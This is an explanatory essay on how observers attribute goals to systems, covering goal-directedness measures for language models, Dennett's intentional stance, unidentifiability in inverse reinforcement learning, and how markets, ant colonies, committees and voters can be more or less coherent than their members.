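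The correction depends on models performing closer to their full ability on the small tasks than on the large ones. If a model falls well short of its ability on both, R* will be too low and the model will look more goal-directed than it is. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that developers have trained to finish quickly might stop measuring because it is successfully pursuing that goal instead.

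For false beliefs, one has to look inside the system. Biehl and Virgo do this without comparing predictions. They assign beliefs to a machine's states and require that these beliefs follow Bayes' theorem and that the machine's outputs be the best actions given those beliefs. In one example, built from a decision problem that Edward Sondik studied, the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1. The machine outputs one of two actions when the number is below 0.1188 and the other when it is above. An observer can interpret the number as the probability that, say, a hidden switch is on. Every input then changes the number exactly as Bayes' theorem requires, and for a certain set of rewards the machine always takes the best action. The machine never receives these rewards, which exist only in the interpretation.

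This reading shows what the machine's states could mean, but its standard is very strict. A system fails if it updates its beliefs only approximately or makes an occasional mistake, so presumably every animal fails.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, apply a looser version of the idea to a large network. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, text maps of grids and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. It made the best move 97 per cent of the time in the smallest grids and 79 per cent in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. But in grids with a key and no door to open, the model picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key.

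Arghal and colleagues then trained a small network to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. The reconstructed maps showed the model and the goal in roughly the right places, with much less detail about walls. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Some of the model's mistakes may therefore be sensible moves based on a false picture of the grid.

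That percentage is probably too high. It was highest in fairly open grids, where two of the four moves are often equally good and a wrong move can match a wrong map by luck. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed map, 87 per cent against 83. Arghal and colleagues think this is because the maps are blurry, and the fit does improve when they allow for several possible positions of the model and the goal. But they haven't shown that the map guides the moves. When they edited the activity in a single layer, at the points where they had read the map, the model's behaviour didn't change.

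### What each method takes as given

All these calculations start from choices that somebody has already made.

| Method | Evidence it needs | Where the candidate goals come from | What else the observer must settle first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices against agents | A record of inputs and outputs | A weighted list of utility functions | The system's boundary, its actions, the possible devices and a model of the surroundings |
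| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | The system's policy or many records of it, and a chance to run other policies | One utility function, or a search over chosen outcomes | Which variables are decisions |
| Causal test | Responses to changes in the world | The experiments pick them out from the variables in the model | Which variables to include, and which are mechanisms |
| Consistency of inner states | The machine's complete workings | A set of rewards that the observer proposes | The boundary, the inputs and the outputs |
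| Correction for ability | Performance on a task and on its parts | The prompt | How the task divides into parts |

The causal test requires the least prior knowledge of goals, but it can't detect a goal if the variables include neither the goal nor any intermediate step towards it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

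The choice of boundary is the hardest of these choices to avoid, and different boundaries can yield different goals. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common reinforcement learning design with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action the critic rates highest. When the experimenter treats the parts separately, the causal test finds two agents. The critic's goal is to make its estimates match the reward, and the actor's goal is to get a high rating from the critic. If the critic's ratings stay fixed, the actor doesn't respond to changes in what its actions do to the world. When the experimenter describes the same system more coarsely, leaving out the critic's estimates, the test finds one agent whose goal is reward and which tries to influence the world to get it. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions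 as accurate, although neither part has the goal that the whole system has.

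## When two interpretations predict equally well, which goals does the system have?

Two observers can describe a system at the same level, watch the same behaviour and still attribute different goals to it. If one of them predicts better, they can settle the matter by comparing their predictions with what the system does. Dennett asks what follows if they predict equally well.

### Jones, Brown and Ella

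Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones uses a simple bar code pattern and allows for plenty of noise when deciding what odds to accept. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and expects only 5% errors. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones answers that Brown has to work hard for each prediction, while his sloppier method lets him make more bets and get just as rich.

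Comparing description lengths can settle part of this argument. If Jones's pattern leaves 25% noise, correcting the errors over 900 dots takes about 730 bits, compared with about 258 for Brown's. Brown's total description is therefore shorter unless his pattern takes at least 472 more bits to state. In any case, the two men hardly contradict each other, because Brown's pattern is Jones's with something added.

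Brown and Jones contradict each other when they interpret a woman called Ella. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires broadly agree but differ on some points, and Brown predicts that she will kill herself while Jones predicts that she won't. Over the years, each wins some of the bets on which they disagree. Dennett supposes that these wins follow no pattern that either man could use to improve his account.

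If Ella does kill herself, Jones can put his mistake down to noise. Dennett thinks this excuse is no worse than Brown's when he wrongly predicted whether she would order the steak or the lobster. An interpreter can't excuse every mistake this way. Someone who insists that Ella thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil, and then has to explain that belief too, has lost the argument. But two accounts could both avoid such strained explanations, predict well for years and still differ on something this important. Dennett concludes that both patterns would then be real, and that no deeper fact would make one of them the true account of Ella's mind.

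A close look at Ella's brain in her last seconds would presumably have supported Brown's interpretation. Dennett accepts this, but says that anyone who looks that closely has given up the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. His conclusion also depends on rejecting Fodor's view that the brain contains sentences stating a person's beliefs and desires. If Ella's brain did contain them, they would show which man was right, however well each had predicted.

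Someone who knew both accounts could predict better than either man. Suppose each man gives his own predictions a 90 per cent probability, and each wins half the bets on which they disagree. On those bets, each man's log loss would average 1.74 bits, while that of a third person who gave each outcome a 50 per cent probability would be 1 bit. Someone making the best available forecast would then attribute neither intention to Ella. This fits Dennett's conclusion but doesn't prove it, because a forecaster who was merely unsure what she had decided would also give each outcome a 50 per cent probability.

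### Translation and temperature

Dennett's argument extends a thesis about language by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Quine held that two manuals for translating the same language could both fit everything its speakers say, yet give translations that differ in meaning. As *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) explains, he was attacking the "museum myth", in which meanings are exhibits and words are their labels. If there are no such exhibits, there is nothing further for a correct manual to match. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* defines the thesis as the claim that nothing objective decides which translation is right. Quine adds in *Pursuit of Truth* (1990), as quoted by EncycloSearch, that even translations of whole sentences may diverge, as long as the translations of other sentences diverge to compensate.

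Davidson extended the thesis from language to all mental states, according to *Measuring the Mental*, but he found it no more alarming than measuring temperature in both Fahrenheit and Celsius. He made the same point about preferences. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent how much someone values three options, then −17, −2 and 13 do so equally well. The second set is the first multiplied by 15, minus 32, so the middle option is still halfway between the other two.

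Forecasters who use these two sets of numbers will never bet against each other, whereas Jones and Brown do, and no formula converts one man's account into the other's. Davidson's comparison therefore describes a much milder indeterminacy, in which interpreters choose only the units. Like Davidson, Dennett accepts Quine's thesis, but he thinks the indeterminacy could extend to whether Ella intends to die. He argues only that a lasting tie between interpretations is possible, and gives no real case of one.

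### Salad at lunch and cake at dinner

Computer scientists face a similar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer a system's goal from its behaviour. They usually state the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a tie between interpretations that could not be broken by betting on the system's behaviour.

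They divide a person into a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and lapses. An observer who knows the person's whole policy π can accept any pair for which

p(R) = π.

McGregor and colleagues showed that every system can be interpreted as an optimal agent, and Armstrong and Mindermann also allow agents that are irrational in any way. Any reward function is then compatible with any policy, because some planner maps that reward function to that policy.

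Suppose Anna always chooses salad over cake at lunch and cake over salad at dinner. Her friends say she wants to eat well but her willpower runs out by evening. At least four other combinations of a goal and a way of choosing would produce the same choices.

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Salad 1, cake 0 (the friends' account) | Picks the best option at lunch and the worst at dinner |
| Salad −1, cake 0 | Picks the worst option at lunch and the best at dinner |
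| 1 for salad at lunch or cake at dinner, otherwise 0 | Always picks the best option |
| −1 for salad at lunch or cake at dinner, otherwise 0 | Always picks the worst option |
| 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and picks salad at lunch and cake at dinner |

An obvious response is to choose the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that states the pair, and prove that this doesn't favour the friends' account. Suppose a program for that account, extended to everything Anna does, takes 1,000 bits. Applying its planner to its reward, which gives Anna's policy, takes another 10 bits, say. Turning the policy into a planner that ignores rewards, and pairing it with a reward of zero, takes 10 more. The new pair takes at most 1,020 bits. The same steps work from any starting pair, so no pair can be more than about 20 bits shorter than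 the one in which Anna wants nothing. The pairs whose planners always pick the best or the worst option have similarly short programs. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds very few bits, so we can't even use simplicity to decide whether Anna wants to eat well or badly.

The proof assumes a programming language that can express these steps briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the friends' account takes one bit, but choosing that language would amount to choosing that account. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because a planner that ignores rewards runs about as fast as the policy itself.

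Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the friends' account is much longer than its rivals. It has to specify which of Anna's choices are lapses, and the policy doesn't include that information. For a real person, it would also have to specify how much each bias affects each choice. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but the argument against relying on simplicity holds without it, since a near tie in simplicity is enough to leave the choice open.

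The same ambiguity affects a chess program. "It wants to win and plays well" is a very short description, and "it wants nothing and makes the moves that would win" is hardly longer. Both compress the program's games enormously. Dennett's test shows that the tendency to find winning moves is a real pattern, but it doesn't determine whether winning belongs in the goal or in the planner. Orseau and colleagues avoided this question by fixing the planner in advance. They assumed that every candidate agent took the best action for its goal, except for occasional random mistakes.

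### Assuming that people are rational

Dennett avoids this problem in much the same way. His forecaster starts by assuming rationality, which rules out planners that ignore the reward or always choose the worst option. He could say that these were never serious candidates, because having a goal partly means acting sensibly on it.

That reply is fair, but it doesn't settle whether Anna's evening cake is a lapse. If Anna is strictly rational, she must want cake at dinner. Many researchers assume instead that people are noisily rational, which means they choose better options more often but make random mistakes. That assumption doesn't support her friends' conclusion either, because random mistakes wouldn't happen every evening. To reach her friends' conclusion, an observer has to assume that Anna has a particular weakness, and a different assumption would lead the observer to attribute a different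 goal to her.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and argue that nobody can deduce them from observation alone. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must already share many of these assumptions. Evolution may explain why we share them, but it can't show that they are true of Anna, because natural selection acts on what an animal does and all the pairs produce the same behavior.

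### Watching an agent in many mazes

Even if we know that an agent is perfectly rational, its behaviour in one environment may fit several goals. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that takes the shortest path through a maze to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from square y and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x allows. An experimenter can find out which is true by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when y is four steps away and x is eleven, it must value y.

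Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can make any action lead to any state needs few experiments to estimate an agent's rewards. In the first experiments, the agent chooses between pairs of states in a knockout tournament that finds the best state and the worst. In later ones, it chooses between staying in some other state and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent is indifferent when α is 0.3, that other state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Each experiment can test many states at once, so for 100 states, about 21 experiments would determine every reward to within one per cent of the range.

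No experiment can determine the zero point or unit of the reward scale, and Amin and Singh rightly treat this ambiguity as superficial. They also acknowledge that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behavior, so they set it aside.

In more realistic simulations, the experimenter could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid, where one square was worth 10 and five others were worth 1. With a single maze, even the best method tested was on average wrong by more than 5 points about the value of at least one square. Moving the walls is therefore a good answer to the claim that behaviour can never reveal a rational agent's goals. It doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because the method assumes that the agent always chooses what is best for it. Even if the experimenter offered Anna every possible menu, each of the five accounts could be extended to fit her choices.

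### When does the ambiguity matter?

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that nobody needs to find the one true reward if all the candidates give the same answer to the question at hand. They work out which changes to a reward function make no difference to which kinds of behaviour. One of these changes, potential shaping, gives each state s a number Φ(s) and replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ with

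R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a parcel, and later points count as much as earlier ones. If Φ is 5 in the corridor and 0 elsewhere, the robot gains 5 points on entering the corridor and loses them on leaving. The total for any route that starts and ends outside the corridor is the same as before. An observer might wonder whether the robot likes corridors, but potential shaping leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. This ambiguity is as harmless as the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius.

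Another kind of ambiguity is harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose a button leads to a red room or a green room with equal probability, and walking away is worth nothing. One agent values each room at 1, while another values red at 3 and green at −1. Pressing the button is worth 1 on average to both, so both press it. If they are noisily rational, they also make mistakes at the same rate. But if someone rewires the button so that it always leads to green, the first agent will still want to press it and the second won't. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the effects of an action change in this way, past behaviour may place no limit on how much the agent values the action. The result assumes that rewards can depend on where an action leads.

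Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, find a similar ambiguity in beliefs. Two models of the world can both fit everything a medical AI system has done, yet lead to different treatment choices once patients take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level.

Economists estimate people's preferences partly to predict the effects of policy changes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study of car ownership in Denmark. The country has long taxed new cars so heavily that past data provide little evidence about the effects of a large tax cut. The study estimated what car owners wanted under the high tax and used this to predict what they would do under a lower one. If several sets of preferences fit the old data but imply different responses to the cut, the forecast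 depends on the assumptions the economists used to choose among them.

All five accounts of Anna predict the same behaviour, so someone who only wants to bet on her meals can use any of them. But they imply different ways to help her. On her friends' account, an assistant should keep cake out of the house in the evening. If she always picks what she likes best, it should buy more cake, and if she wants nothing, the shopping doesn't matter. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall. That reward function fits Anna's behaviour, as every reward function does.

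Researchers who infer the goals of language models should keep this in mind. *IR³* (2026) treats a trained model as its earlier self plus a reward, with

π_trained = π_before × exp(R/β) / Z,

where β sets the strength of the reward's effect and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Apart from a constant for each prompt, R is then β times the logarithm of how much likelier training has made a response. If training broke a model so that it repeated itself endlessly, the formula would give it a reward for repetition. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the model is trying to achieve anything, though the reward may still be a useful summary of what changed.

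### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that how a person reaches a decision could reveal more than the decision itself. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only four tens can beat. Bob is betting as though he has them, and Alice calls. Her call fits two goals that are opposites in this hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that he is probably bluffing, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have judged from his manner that he really has the tens.

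If we could see that Alice's decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's manner, we would have good evidence that she wanted the money. We would still have to identify which process in her brain estimated the cards, and brain processes aren't labelled. We could also separate the two explanations by watching other hands, such as one in which Alice knew what Bob was holding. So the example shows that inner evidence can save an observer time, but not that it can separate explanations whose predictions agree in every situation.

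Some of those pairs may not differ in any way worth discovering. One chess program may give each move a score and play the move with the highest, while another gives each move a penalty and plays the move with the lowest. Anyone who reads the code can tell them apart, but nobody would say that the second program wants to lose. For the chess program, reversing both the reward and the planner is only a change of units, as Davidson would say.

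Anna is a harder case, because it matters to her whether the cake is a lapse. A brain scan might show that tiredness disrupts her choices in the evening but not at lunch. That would support her friends' view, but only if we assume that what she chooses when rested is a better guide to what she wants.

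## Can a whole be coherent when its parts are not, and the reverse?

Anna's friends blame her willpower when she eats cake in the evening, but nobody can test her willpower apart from the rest of her. Groups such as markets, ant colonies and committees are easier to study because researchers can test the members individually, test the group and compare the results. Some groups are more coherent than their members, and others are less coherent.

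### Shoppers who choose at random

Economists expect people to buy less of a good when its price rises, and usually explain this by assuming people are rational. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker argued that they don't need the assumption. He imagined consumers who spend their whole income but choose what to buy at random, with every affordable combination equally likely.

Suppose each shopper has €100 to divide between apples and other goods, all priced at €1 each. The number of apples a shopper buys is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, so the average is 50. If apples go up to €2, nobody can buy more than 50, and the average falls to 25. For an income M and an apple price p, the average is M/(2p). The average falls partly because the higher price makes shoppers poorer, but Sundstrom (2014) points out that it would fall even if someone compensated them for the increase. With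 an extra €50 each, they could still afford 50 apples and 50 other goods, yet they would buy only 37.5 apples on average.

Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, adds that with two goods the average choices satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard test of coherence. Under this axiom, someone who buys one basket when they could have bought another must not buy the other when they can still afford the first. The average never breaks this rule, although a single random shopper soon would. The crowd buys exactly what one rational shopper would buy to maximize the number of apples times the number of other goods, so it has a utility function even though none of its members prefers any basket to another.

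The coherence comes from the budget, which limits what the shoppers can buy, regardless of what they want. Becker's other irrational consumers, whom Peck (2004) also describes, ignore prices and try to buy what they bought last time, but some have to change their purchases when they can no longer afford them. A tidy demand curve is therefore weak evidence that buyers are rational. Experimenters have since used random shoppers as a rival explanation of people's purchases, and *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six such experiments.

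An article on Econlib objects that the argument works only when a constraint directly changes what people can choose. It also cites the economist Israel Kirzner's 1962 reply to Becker. Becker's shoppers take prices as given, but somebody has to set them, and Kirzner thought that at least some people must act purposefully for a market to reach equilibrium.

### A market of random traders

Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder later built a market whose traders set the prices even though none of them seemed to act purposefully. Sunder (2023) describes its origin in *The importance of structural rationality*. After the stock market crash of 1987, he taught a course on program trading in which students wrote programs to trade against one another, and they asked him to enter one too. He and Gode wrote a single line of code. It made each seller ask for a random price between its cost and $200, and each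 buyer offer a random price between zero and the good's value to it. Twelve copies traded with one another about as successfully as people did, and Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug.

The programs traded in a double auction, where buyers can post bids and sellers asking prices at any time, and a sale happens whenever a bid meets an asking price. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, measured the share of the largest possible total profit that the traders together earned. Duffy (2006), in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, gives the averages.

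| Traders | Share of possible profit earned |
|---|---|
| Random, and free to trade at a loss | 78.3% |
| Random, but never trading at a loss | 98.7% |
| People | 97.6% |

A small example shows why the middle figure is so high. Suppose the good is worth $100 to one buyer and $60 to another, and costs one seller $20 and another $70. The most profitable arrangement is a single sale from the $20 seller to the $100 buyer, which yields $80. If instead the $60 buyer deals with the $20 seller and the $100 buyer with the $70 seller, the two sales still yield $40 + $30 = $70. Such bad pairings are also fairly rare, because a buyer with a higher limit tends to make higher bids. Sunder analyzed a simple model with one buyer and one seller who should trade and any number of others who should not, and found that expected efficiency never fell below about 80%.

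The market as a whole thus comes close to maximising total profit, a goal that none of its traders has. But Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, dispute the claim that the auction explains this result. Gode and Sunder described the ban on losses as a form of market discipline. A real market could not impose it, because the organisers don't know what the good is worth to each buyer and can't stop anyone from bringing more money than that. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the ban is a rule of individual rationality, which Gode and Sunder had built into the traders. This seems right. The traders have one stable preference, for not losing money, and the auction uses it to produce close to the maximum total profit.

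Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that prices settle down when traders act randomly. They found that the typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. So the random market looks erratic to an observer who records prices, even though it looks coherent to one who records who ends up with the goods.

The auction's rules matter as well. Gode and Sunder cancelled all outstanding bids and asking prices after every sale, so the programs kept drawing new random numbers. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, simulated 200 random traders with and without this rule. Average efficiency fell from 91% to 50% without it, because traders whose offers stayed on the books got only one try. Duffy describes another variant, in which traders get a new unit to buy or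 sell after each sale. Prices among random traders then don't settle, while human traders still find the equilibrium.

### Majorities and ant colonies

Becker's shoppers make mistakes in every direction, and the mistakes cancel. The French mathematician Condorcet found in 1785 that voting can do the same for judgments. Suppose that each voter has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and that the voters' errors are independent. With three voters, the chance that all are right is 0.216 and the chance that exactly two are right is 0.432, so the majority is right 65% of the time. With 101 voters, the chance is

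Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 51 to 101,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. This comes to about 98%.

Independence is the condition that most often fails. Suppose a newspaper is also right 60% of the time, and on each question every voter has a 50% chance of believing it and otherwise uses their own judgment. When the newspaper is right, each voter is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the majority is almost certainly right. When the newspaper is wrong, that probability falls to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the majority is almost certainly wrong. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority of all 101 voters is now right only about as often as a single voter.

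*Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* (Sasaki and Pratt, 2011) reports an experiment in which *Temnothorax* ants chose between two nests, sometimes with an unattractive third nest as a decoy. The decoy changed which of the first two nests isolated ants preferred, but it did not change the preference of whole colonies. This is more surprising than it first appears, because voting amplifies a mistake that most voters share. If each of 101 independent voters has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only 2% of the time.

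These ants like dark nests with narrow entrances. Suppose one nest has a narrow entrance but is bright, and another is dark but has a wide entrance. Now add a decoy with an entrance as narrow as the first nest's but an even brighter interior. The decoy is worse than the first nest, and the comparison may make the first nest seem better. Since the decoy would bias every ant toward the first nest, a colony that polled ants who had seen all three nests would make this mistake more reliably than a single ant does.

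Colonies choose nests differently from single ants. Chan, Weinberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* that scouts inspect possible nests and lead other ants to the ones they prefer, usually sooner if the nest is good. Once enough ants have gathered in a nest, they start carrying the rest of the colony there. The colony compares the nests through the speed at which ants gather in them, even if no ant compares them. A scout that has seen only one nest can't be misled by comparing it with a decoy. Sasaki and Pratt had predicted that spreading a decision over many ants would protect it in some such way.

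Unlike the ants, the slime mould *Physarum*, a single spreading cell without a brain, changes its preference between two foods when a third is on offer. Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, attribute the difference to the strength of feedback, meaning how strongly existing support for an option attracts more. In their model with three options, weak feedback left only 36% of the group committed to the best one. Stronger feedback could raise this to 96%, but the group could then also settle on a poorer option that gained an early lead. The best strength depends on the number of options, so a group whose feedback suits four options may choose badly between two. They think that feedback is strong in slime moulds, whose tubes between food sources grow quickly and persist, and weaker in the ants.

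### Coherent voters, incoherent votes

Condorcet also found that a group of perfectly coherent voters can be incoherent. Suppose three people rank three options as follows.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority preference is therefore a cycle, so the money pump can work on the committee. A different majority approves each of the three paid swaps, and all three members end up worse off. Whoever runs the meeting can also get any result by choosing the order of the votes. For example, if B faces C first, B wins and then loses to A.

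Such cycles need not be common. If all six rankings are equally likely for each voter, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a cycle. But majority voting can still produce one, however sensible the voters are.

The same trouble arises with judgments as with rankings. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) describe a court that must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

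| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A court can accept two premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them, even though each judge reasons correctly. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In another of their examples, three workers who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety guard. They agree to give it up if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss. Each worker doubts a different point, so all three oppose the sacrifice, even though two of the three accept each point.

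List and Pettit prove that the problem goes beyond majority voting. Suppose a procedure accepts any combination of rational opinions, treats all members alike, and settles every question by applying the same rule to the members' answers to that question. No such procedure can guarantee that the group's judgments will be complete and consistent. Mongin (2018) writes in *Judgment Aggregation* that other theorems soon superseded this one. In a second paper, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) compare their theorem with earlier results about preferences, the subject of the most famous impossibility theorem, proved by the economist Kenneth Arrow.

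A group can still be consistent if it gives up one of the conditions. The workers could vote only on the three premises and accept whatever follows, or vote only on the sacrifice and leave the reasons aside. The same problem can arise over time. A political party may vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then find in September that most members oppose cutting other spending, so that it must overrule a majority on one of these issues to stay consistent.

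A forecaster who asked the three workers about the pay sacrifice would hear each of them reject it, and would predict that the company would keep the pay rise. But if the company votes on premises, it will give up the rise. In their book *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that a group organised to keep its judgments consistent can be an agent in its own right, with attitudes that nobody can infer from its members' attitudes one question at a time. The group's attitudes still depend on its members, and a forecaster who knew all their answers and the voting procedure could work out the decision. But after many decisions, it may be much easier to predict the next one from what the company is already committed to.

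### Two sensible shoppers

A group of rational people can be incoherent as a whole even when they simply spend their own money, without an artificial way of combining their preferences such as voting. Suppose, for example, that Nina and Omar each have €12 to spend on bread and milk. Nina buys up to six bottles of milk before she buys any bread, and Omar buys up to six loaves before he buys any milk.

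| Prices | Nina buys | Omar buys | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread €1, milk €2 | 6 milk | 6 bread, 3 milk | 6 bread, 9 milk |
| Bread €2, milk €1 | 3 bread, 6 milk | 6 bread | 9 bread, 6 milk |

Both are rational, and a simple utility function describes each of them. But together they buy more milk when milk is expensive and more bread when bread is expensive. On each occasion they could have bought the other occasion's basket for €21 and had €3 left. Treated as a single consumer, they therefore violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, which Becker's random crowd satisfies.

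In the early 1970s the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved how far this can go. Their result concerns excess demand, which is the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount they already own. Write down almost any rule that assigns an excess demand to every set of prices. The rule has to meet only three conditions:

- Small changes in prices lead to small changes in demand.
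- Doubling every price changes nothing.
- The total value of excess demand is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell.

For any such rule, some group of rational consumers will together follow it exactly, as long as no price gets too close to zero. The group needs no more consumers than there are goods. So an economist who knows only that everyone is rational knows very little about the economy as a whole. It may have several equilibria, and prices may never settle at any of them.

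The theorem allows the economist to choose the consumers' tastes and possessions freely, so it doesn't imply that real economies are this irregular. Nina and Omar produce their odd result because there are only two of them and their tastes are extreme and opposite. In a large and varied population, limited budgets may make total demand more regular, much as they do for Becker's shoppers. But that regularity would come from the variety of the people and the limits on their spending, not from their rationality.

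Economists often avoid the problem by modelling a whole economy as one "representative agent" who maximises a utility function. In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992), Alan Kirman argued that economists have no good reason to expect a collection of rational people to act like one rational person. Even if one utility function fits the group's past choices, the representative agent may respond to a new tax differently from the people it stands for, or prefer one policy when all of them prefer another. The combined behaviour of simple individuals can be so complicated that a single agent would need very peculiar tastes to match it.

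Kirman's point about policies is the most serious problem for anyone trying to identify a group's goals, because a utility function can fit what the group does and still be a bad guide to what would make anyone in it better off.

### A couple that must agree

Wentworth's online post *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes a committee that makes a change only if no member objects. Such a committee is neither fully coherent nor incoherent in the usual way. For example, Nina and Omar might have a holiday voucher that they will exchange only if both prefer the new holiday. Nina would most like seven days in Lisbon, then five days in Lisbon, then a week in Oslo. Omar would most like a week in Oslo, then seven days in Lisbon, then five days in Lisbon.

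Omar and Nina will swap a voucher for five days in Lisbon for one for seven. But they won't swap either Lisbon voucher for the Oslo one, or the Oslo one for either of those, because Omar prefers Oslo, Nina prefers Lisbon, and each refuses the swap the other wants. Nobody can run a money pump on them, because every swap they accept makes both of them better off, and no series of such swaps can lead back to the voucher they started with.

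Yet no single utility function represents the couple. They won't swap Oslo for either five or seven days in Lisbon, and they won't make either swap in reverse. A utility function would therefore have to give both Lisbon stays the same utility as Oslo, and so the same utility as each other, but the couple always accept the longer stay over the shorter one. Their preferences are incomplete, which violates the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. To predict where they will go, an observer has to know which voucher they got first.

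Wentworth suggests that many systems that seem to have goals may be more like such committees than like maximisers of one utility function. One of his examples is a financial market, which may have no utility function of its own even if it offers outsiders no riskless profit.

Wentworth and David Lorell later argued, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), that the members of such a committee have a reason to bargain until its preferences are complete. Suppose the couple will receive one of two equally likely offers. One is worth 10 to Nina and costs Omar 4, and the other is worth 10 to Omar and costs Nina 4. If each can veto an offer, they will reject whichever comes. If they agree beforehand to accept either, each can expect to gain ½ × 10 − ½ × 4 = 3. A couple who always made such bargains would maximise a weighted sum of their two utilities, which is a single utility function. This works only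 if they bargain before they know which offer is coming and then keep their word. If a committee's members can't bind themselves to such agreements, its preferences may stay incomplete permanently.

### Agents made of agents

Each of these cases has its own mathematics, but Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on complex systems of people and AI, wants a general theory of what he calls hierarchical agency, in which agents consist of smaller agents, such as firms made of departments and states made of citizens. His test for a larger agent, which he takes from Dennett, is that the intentional stance has to be useful for both the whole and its parts. Gode and Sunder's market would fail this test at the level of the traders, because one line of code describes each of them completely.

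Kulveit wants the theory to represent a firm and its employees as the same kind of mathematical object. It should allow them to have different beliefs, and to have goals about each other, as when a firm wants its staff to be more loyal. Game theory represents the players well, but it usually doesn't treat the group they form as another player. Kulveit compares the subject today to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals and gamblers each knew something about strategy but had no common mathematics. He also wants to express mathematically whether a whole treats its parts kindly. He is interested partly in AI systems, since training may give a model several conflicting objectives.

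Kulveit extends the idea to human minds, but one could object that parts of minds are often not usefully seen as agents. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with Filan, he describes the brain as a general system for predicting what the senses will report, joined to much older circuits that keep variables such as body temperature within limits. The temperature circuits work much like a thermostat, so saying that they want warmth adds little. They would fail Kulveit's own test, as would most of the processes that pick out edges in an image or keep a person upright.

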